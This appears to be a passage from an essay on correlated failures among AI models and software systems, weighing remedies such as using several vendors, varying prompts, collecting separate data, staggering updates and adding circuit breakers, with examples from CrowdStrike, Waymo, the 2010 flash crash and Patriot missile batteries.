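The most obvious remedy for monoculture is to buy models from more than one vendor. In Begin and colleagues' experiments, the correlation was about 0.68 between copies of the same model but 0.40 between different models. Ten agents from different families would therefore be equivalent to about 2.2 independent agents, compared with 1.4 for ten copies of the same model.

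This is a real gain, but smaller than buyers might expect. Suppose a weapon may fire only if two programs both classify a target as hostile, and each program wrongly does so for 1 per cent of friendly aircraft. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about one friendly aircraft in 10,000. With a correlation of *r*, the probability that both are wrong is

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is each program's error rate. With *r* at 0.40, this comes to about one aircraft in 250. The second program prevents about 60 per cent of the errors, but the buyer who assumed independence will see 40 times as many as he planned for. Requiring agreement also makes the weapon more likely to miss a real attack, because either program can then block the shot by mistake.

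Programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently, as the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986. They had students at two universities work separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently, and in the worst cases eight failed at once.

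The programmers had not copied each other, but some parts of the problem were harder than others, such as the geometry of points that lie in a straight line, and different people made mistakes in the same places. Jo and colleagues describe this effect of question difficulty, and here it caused versions to fail together. All 27 versions also followed one specification, so every careful programmer would have reproduced any mistake in it.

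Developers can also vary a single model by giving its copies different roles, which requires only different instructions. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies roles such as a sceptic or an expert in the subject, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no detectable loss of accuracy. Varying how random each copy's answers were reduced the correlation by about as much but lowered accuracy somewhat.

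Training several models on the same data is less useful when the failures come from gaps in the data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes shared failures caused by such gaps from those caused by chance events during training. Training a model again may help with chance failures, but when the data lack some kind of case, every model trained on them is likely to fail, and only more data will help.

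For example, suppose that one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model handles correctly only if its training data includes a member. If five banks all train on the same random sample of 3,000 applicants, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the sample includes no one from the group and all five models fail. If each bank instead collects its own sample of 3,000, the chance that all five models fail is about one in three million. A single model trained on all 15,000 applicants would have the same chance of failing. For this kind of error, the extra data reduces the risk, and pooling it makes little difference.

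### Staggered updates

A developer can also release new software to a few machines first and check for problems before releasing it to the rest. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The crashes began almost immediately, so a trial on a small share of the machines would have revealed the fault in time to protect the others. CrowdStrike later adopted staggered releases.

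Rare faults are harder to catch by trying a release on a small part of the fleet. The first known case of Waymo's school-bus fault came 33 days after the faulty release, with about 3,000 cars on the road. If that delay is a fair guide, a trial on 1 per cent of the fleet would have taken about 100 times as long to produce a case, or roughly nine years. Deliberately testing the cars around school buses would have been much quicker.

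Staggering updates also has risks. Old and new versions run side by side for a while, and a mixture of the two caused the disaster at Knight Capital. If the update fixes a security flaw, the machines updated last stay exposed for longer, and attackers can study the fix to learn what the flaw was.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops a whole system when something looks wrong, before anyone has found the cause. Its advantage over the other remedies is that it doesn't require knowing in advance which systems will fail together. The five-second trading pause in 2010 worked even though nobody yet understood the crash.

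The 2010 flash crash suggests that a trading pause should stop buyers and sellers together and let them return together. The exchange's pause did this, while the market makers' separate pauses removed buyers and left sellers free to continue. After the crash, American regulators introduced trading halts for individual shares. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 of these halts, many of them in funds whose value depends on the prices of other shares, and they made it harder for traders to work out what shares and funds were worth.

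A market can also stop more easily than most other systems. Investors can usually wait five seconds, or even a day. A stationary car may block an ambulance, and a Patriot battery that shuts down lets missiles through. When a circuit breaker stops such a system, something different has to take over, such as a crew who can identify aircraft without the computer's classification. That crew would have to practise regularly, but Hawley reported in 2017 that Patriot crews still got too little training.
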